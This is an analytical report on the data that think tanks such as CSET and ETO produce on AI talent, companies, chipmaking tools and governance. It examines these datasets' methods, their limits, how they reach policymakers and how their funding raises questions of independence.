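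*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Zegart and Johnston found 211 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, including 201 with a known affiliation. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had had an American affiliation at some point, but only 15 of the 201 had one in 2025. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities are training researchers who then take their skills to China.

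The DeepSeek study can't show how many Chinese researchers generally return to China, because it included only people who had contributed to DeepSeek's papers. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who stayed in California and joined Google would almost certainly have been left out. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and counted who left, which is the right way to measure retention. The DeepSeek study better supports the claim that a leading Chinese company can recruit most of its staff in China.

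That finding depends on matching names correctly, and some of the matches look doubtful. The American institutions where DeepSeek authors supposedly worked in 2025 include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex had probably merged different people with similar names, a particular risk with names such as "B. Zhang". Such mistakes add foreign experience that the DeepSeek author never had. But OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so it also misses people who studied abroad without publishing there. Zegart and Johnston give no error rate, and it is hard to tell which problem is bigger. Their "researchers" also include people whom DeepSeek credited for data annotation, business or compliance work.

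The Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese affiliations, almost the same share as in the original study. The newer figure is based on a less complete sample, because 85 of the 356 authors (24%) had no known affiliation, compared with 10% in the original study.

### What surveys add

Surveys can collect citizenship data and reach people who never publish. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham used an annual census of new PhD graduates of American universities to study whether foreign students intended to stay in the country. Such intentions correlate strongly with what graduates later do, but they don't show who actually stayed.

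To measure who actually stayed, CSET used the National Science Foundation's Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which contacts people after they graduate. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022) covers more than 178,000 foreigners who earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2000 and 2015. In February 2017, about 77% still lived in the United States. The rate was about 90% for Chinese citizens, 87% for Indians and 66% for everyone else.

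The survey samples only about 10% of past graduates. Its weak point is that graduates living abroad are less likely to respond, which could make the stay rate look too high. Non-response was a bigger problem in the 2019 survey. OODA Loop, a security and technology news site, quotes CSET's explanation that it could not get reliable estimates from that survey for individual countries such as China and India.

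In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured emigration without a survey. They collected dissertations from 1980 to 2019 and linked graduates to their later papers with a machine-learning model trained on scientists' self-reported careers. About 10% of graduates who kept publishing had left the United States within five years and 25% within 15. For those whose dissertations related to AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%.

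The 25% is not directly comparable with the 23% of CSET's graduates who had left, because Shvadron and colleagues, unlike CSET, include American graduates, who seldom emigrate. They note that the 15-year rate is about half the foreign share of graduates. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates had left. CSET, by contrast, found that no graduating class since 2000 had lost more than 35%.

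Shvadron and colleagues consider their results consistent with the surveys, but this gap needs explaining. The most likely reason is that their study could only follow people who kept publishing. Foreign graduates who take jobs in American industry often stop publishing, so they disappear from the data while still living in the country. CSET's figure, though almost ten years old, is probably better for estimating how many foreign PhDs remain, while the newer one is better for studying academic scientists.

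### PARAT and the cost of keeping a tool running

PARAT, the Private-Sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, combined several of these methods to track companies. It showed AI papers, patents and staff for hundreds of firms, including all those in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When ETO launched its version in June 2024, it suggested that users compare the sizes of Walmart's and Google's AI workforces, or look for companies with many AI patents but few papers.

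Much of this work was manual. ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, the documentation of the underlying dataset, credits 15 people with collecting and enriching the data. Annotators matched every company to its identifiers in other databases and wrote search patterns to catch the different forms of its name. To count staff, CSET used LinkedIn profiles processed by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that sorts jobs into 1,000 roles. CSET researchers identified 111 of these roles as highly technical and 26 as borderline. They then counted people as AI workers only if they worked in data science or technical research and met certain degree requirements.

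ETO stopped updating its figures on companies' AI workforces in late 2024, within months of the launch, while it dealt with changes to the data it received. It said it expected to resume, but the final version of the dataset, from 14 October 2025, still contains the 2024 figures. They were about a year old by then, in a field that hires quickly.

ETO took PARAT offline on 11 May 2026, along with ORCA, a tracker of open-source software. In *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*, ETO said that a growing collection of tools "requires difficult prioritization choices" and that it wanted to focus on other tools, such as AGORA and the Map of Science. It did not mention the stalled workforce data, a loss of funding or a lack of users, so none of these is an established cause.

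PARAT, which lasted less than two years on ETO's site, shows why a public tool keeps costing money after launch. Company data need the same constant maintenance as paper counts, and companies also merge and change their names. A small data team can't keep this up for every tool it has built, and each new one takes engineers' time away from the old ones. PARAT's last dataset and its code remain available to download, but anyone who wants current figures would have to take over the upkeep.

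## How does the data reach policymakers, and how far can they rely on it?

Evidence-based policy means basing public decisions on systematic evidence about a problem and which remedies work, rather than on habit or anecdote. Think tank data on AI mostly supplies evidence about the problem. For example, sales figures for Chinese toolmakers show how quickly these companies are catching up, but not whether American export controls slow them down.

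### Routes from dataset to official

CSET's findings reach officials through reports, briefings, testimony, public tools and other organisations' publications. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) counts more than 50 reports, over 300 briefings and eight testimonies that year. With about six briefings for every report, much of what officials learn from CSET probably reaches them in conversation. Officials also influence what CSET studies. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the research agenda combines questions from policymakers and other leaders with topics that staff propose.

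The people who testified in 2023 were mostly policy researchers and CSET's director, but data staff sometimes meet legislators too. In December 2023, Daniel Chou, the data scientist who later co-wrote the study of Chinese military contracts, took part in the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues organised.

Other organisations also republish CSET's data. Stanford's AI Index used CSET as a data partner for its 2023 chapter on research, and Our World in Data uses CSET's figures on papers and investment. An official who finds the same number in two places may therefore be looking at one count published twice.

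### China's chipmaking tools

ETO's Supply Chain Explorer includes each country's share of the world market for machines that make computer chips. CSET updated it in 2025 and published an analysis that July. It discussed the results with industry experts and former government officials on 16 July, and the press reported the findings. In September 2026, Hanna Dohmen, a policy analyst, and Jacob Feldgoise, the senior data research analyst, repeated the analysis with 2025 data in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*.

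They found that Chinese companies had 12.6% of the market for tools that polish silicon wafers flat, 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% for deposition tools, which add thin layers of material. Their share was only 0.2% in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto the wafer. Their largest gain, 2.8 percentage points, was in ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, after they had lost share in that market over the previous five years. In 2025 they lost share in every major category of tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

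These numbers matter in Washington because the United States restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but they can support opposite arguments. Supporters of the controls can point to lithography, where China still depends almost entirely on foreign suppliers. Opponents can reply that the controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers. CSET attributes China's progress to state funding and the restrictions, and market shares alone can't show how much each contributed.

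A single year's change is also weak evidence of a trend. CSET reported in 2025 that China's share of polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Two years later, it had risen by less than two more percentage points.

### AGORA

AGORA, ETO's archive of AI laws and standards, shows officials which rules already exist. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes how people and programs find, screen and annotate the texts. The archive held just over 330 documents when the paper was published and has since grown to more than 1,000. Each entry has a plain-English summary and tags for subjects such as risks and governance strategies. CSET hosts the website and data, while teams at Purdue University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University help find and annotate documents.

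Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* explains that an entry may be a whole law or only the part of a longer law that deals with AI, so counts of entries are easy to misread. CSET used AGORA to analyse "147 AI-related laws" that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that most came from National Defense Authorization Acts. Congress normally passes one of these defence policy acts a year, so at least 74 of the 147 "laws" must be parts of about five acts. A policymaker who cited 147 as the number of AI laws passed would greatly overstate it.

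CSET says that policymakers in the United States and the European Union have used AGORA, but gives no example of a decision that changed as a result. Researchers' use of AGORA is easier to confirm. In 2025, MIT researchers worked with two CSET colleagues, one of them a data research analyst, to classify more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover.

### Being cited and changing a decision

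CSET's clearest example of official use is the first-year report of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House. CSET says the May 2023 report cited the center's research heavily and highlighted its recommendations on immigration. CSET's work therefore reached an official audience, but the committee, like CSET, could only give advice.

CSET says its early research on the semiconductor supply chain "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. This is plausible, but chip companies and many legislators also wanted the subsidies. Better evidence of CSET's influence would be a provision that changed after a CSET briefing, or a legislator's account of why a provision changed.

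Officials often fail to act even on evidence they helped produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that American city departments ran between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested whether a new or reworded message, such as a letter or email, made residents more likely to respond. By 2021, the cities had adopted a tested message from only 27% of the trials.

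The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 10 of the 33 messages that had a statistically significant benefit (30%) and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or a harmful one (25%). Experts had predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the beneficial messages. Whether a city already sent a similar message mattered much more. Cities kept 14 of 21 changes to existing communications (67%) but only 6 of 52 new communications (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia, since a department can easily put new wording into a letter it already sends.

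The trials tested the messages, but nobody assigned cities at random to revise an old message or write a new one, so other differences between the projects could explain part of the gap. City letters are also very different from export controls, and the 27% is not an estimate for think tank research. Still, these officials had taken part in the trials, which should have made them more willing than most to use the results. If inertia works the same way in Washington, a finding that fits into the annual defence act is more likely to be used than one that requires a new programme.

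### Why CSET and ASPI disagreed

Officials who want to act on the data may get different answers from two think tanks. The Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) ranks countries by their highly cited research. In 2023 CSET compared ASPI's results for 2018–2022 with its own. ASPI had found that China led the United States in highly cited machine learning papers and that the two were about level in natural language processing. CSET found the United States ahead in both.

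Both institutes defined "highly cited" as the top 10% of papers by citations, but they differed in four other ways.

| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Six merged sources, one of them Chinese-language | Web of Science |
| Method of finding relevant papers | A model that predicts each paper's field | Keyword searches of titles and abstracts |
| Credit for joint papers | Full counting | Fractional counting |
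| Group used to find the top 10% | Papers in the same subject field | Papers in ASPI's chosen technology areas |

The first two choices determine which papers are counted. CSET's tests of four search methods showed that the choice of method can change China's share of AI papers by nine percentage points. The comparison group matters because a machine learning paper with 30 citations might be in the top 10% of all computer science papers but not of a set of popular AI papers.

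Fractional counting divides one credit among a paper's authors instead of giving each country a whole one. If two French authors and one Spanish author write a paper together, France gets two-thirds of the credit and Spain gets one-third. ASPI also splits an author's share between institutions, so if the Spanish author has a second post in Portugal, Spain and Portugal get one-sixth each.

| | France | Spain | Portugal | Total |
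|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Full counting, with the second post | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting, with the second post | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Full counting measures how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting is better for dividing up the world's output, because the countries' credits add up to the number of papers. But it assumes that every author contributed equally, which is often false. CSET prefers full counting because nobody can observe how much each author did.

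CSET's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this choice matters. In 2021, papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers made up 28% of America's highly cited AI papers and about 17% of China's. For every 100 American papers, then, 28 were joint, which implies that China had about 165, a ratio of 1.65 to 1 under full counting. Splitting the joint papers equally leaves the United States with 86 and China with 151, or about 1.75 to 1.

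Fractional counting therefore favours China, as ASPI's results do, but only by about 6% in this example. Joint papers with other countries, which the estimate ignores, could make the effect larger or smaller. Unless the two countries were very close in machine learning, the other three differences probably matter more. CSET's comparison can't show which difference matters most, because all four are present at once. To find out, a data team would have to change one choice at a time and recalculate the result each time.

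The answer also depends on how broadly the subject is defined. CSET found that, for AI as a whole, China published more highly cited papers than the United States in the same five years. An official who asks which country leads in AI research could therefore get either answer from CSET alone.

ASPI (2024) later extended its tracker to cover 64 technologies and papers from 2003 to 2023, still using Web of Science and fractional counting. It also compares a country's share of highly cited papers with its H-index, the largest number *h* for which the country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If the two measures put different countries first, ASPI considers the race too close to call. This is a sensible check, but both measures use the same papers, so it won't catch a mistake in the keyword search.

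Some of ASPI's other choices affect its warnings. It rates a technology's monopoly risk as high if the leading country has at least three times the runner-up's research and eight of the world's top ten institutions. In the 2024 update, ASPI split the University of California into its campuses and merged several American health institutes into one. Such changes can move institutions into or out of the top ten even if nobody's research has changed.

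### What paper counts miss

CSET warns that published research is only one input to innovation, especially in fields where militaries or companies do most of the work and publish little. If a company keeps its best method secret, that method isn't included in its country's publication count.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Between 2010 and 2022, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10% of its other papers. Foreign partners may have improved the research. But stronger Chinese researchers may find it easier to attract partners, and a paper with authors in two countries may simply reach more readers.

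The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American technology policy group, argues that measures of research or investment alone are not enough for policy decisions. Its Tech Scorecard also covers industrial capacity, markets, talent and government policy. Analysts rate the United States and China from 1 to 5 on each measure and give more weight to those they consider most important. This gives a fuller picture but makes the result depend more on expert judgement. SCSP acknowledges this limitation, and says that it lacks classified information and that Chinese data may be missing or wrong.

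AI-written papers could make counting even harder. If researchers in one country adopt AI writing tools faster than researchers elsewhere, that country's share of papers could rise without any increase in useful research.

Counting only highly cited papers doesn't completely solve this problem. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, so 100 are in the top 10%. If authors add 1,000 weak papers that nobody cites, the top 10% grows to 200, and 100 papers that previously missed the cutoff now count as highly cited.

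CSET advises researchers to state the limits of their data throughout a publication, explain how the collection method may affect the results, and avoid conclusions that go beyond the sample. It also asks them to disclose their sources and methods, although it accepts that contracts with data suppliers occasionally prevent this. It treats its own comparisons of countries as one piece of evidence, not a verdict on who is winning an "AI race". These are good rules, but they apply only to CSET's own publications, and a journalist or legislator can still quote a figure without its caveat.

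### Who pays for the data

In October 2023, Politico criticised Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, for its influence on AI policy. Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to the summary of Politico's report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from immediate rules for technology companies to AI's long-term risks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, and argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside that circle.

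The fellowships are separate from CSET's datasets, but the same concern applies to the datasets because Open Philanthropy is by far CSET's largest donor. According to CSET, it gave $55 million to launch the centre in 2019 and later added $42 million. When CSET announced the enlarged grant, it put its total funding at more than $100 million over five years, so Open Philanthropy may have provided around nine-tenths of the money. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, also used to work at Open Philanthropy.

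CSET replies that it takes no direction from donors and doesn't lobby. Its then director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023), "We don't have an ideology when we start a piece". Staff must declare outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET may add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. These rules work well for an analyst who owns shares in a chip company, but less well for the centre's dependence on one donor, which can't be solved by taking someone off a project. Murdick promised in the 2023 annual report to diversify the funding.

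Google.org's $2 million grant for better research data raises the same question on a smaller scale. Google is a leading AI developer, and CSET's data can influence how officials see the industry. CSET also lists Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Scale AI as donors of much smaller amounts. However, CSET has still examined donors' businesses, publishing data on how Alphabet, Google's parent company, and two rivals spend to create demand for their cloud services.

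The terms of a grant may matter more than the donor's identity. A speaker in Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) argued that short-term project funding often limits a think tank's independence more than general support does. If so, Google.org's grant, which pays for a particular set of tools, could restrict the data team more per dollar than Open Philanthropy's money. But Open Philanthropy gave so much more that losing its support would have done far more damage to CSET.

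Open code and data can settle some of these doubts. Anyone can download AGORA's texts, summaries and tags to check whether a law has the right label or to apply a different definition of risk. If a donor's preferences had distorted the labels, an outsider could find out. Investment and workforce figures are harder to check because commercial suppliers control much of the underlying data.

Open data can't show why CSET built one dataset and not another. An accurate count of AI safety papers could still draw attention away from a subject that nobody paid to measure. To test whether donors influence which datasets CSET builds, an outsider would need its rejected project ideas and grant proposals as well as its published work.
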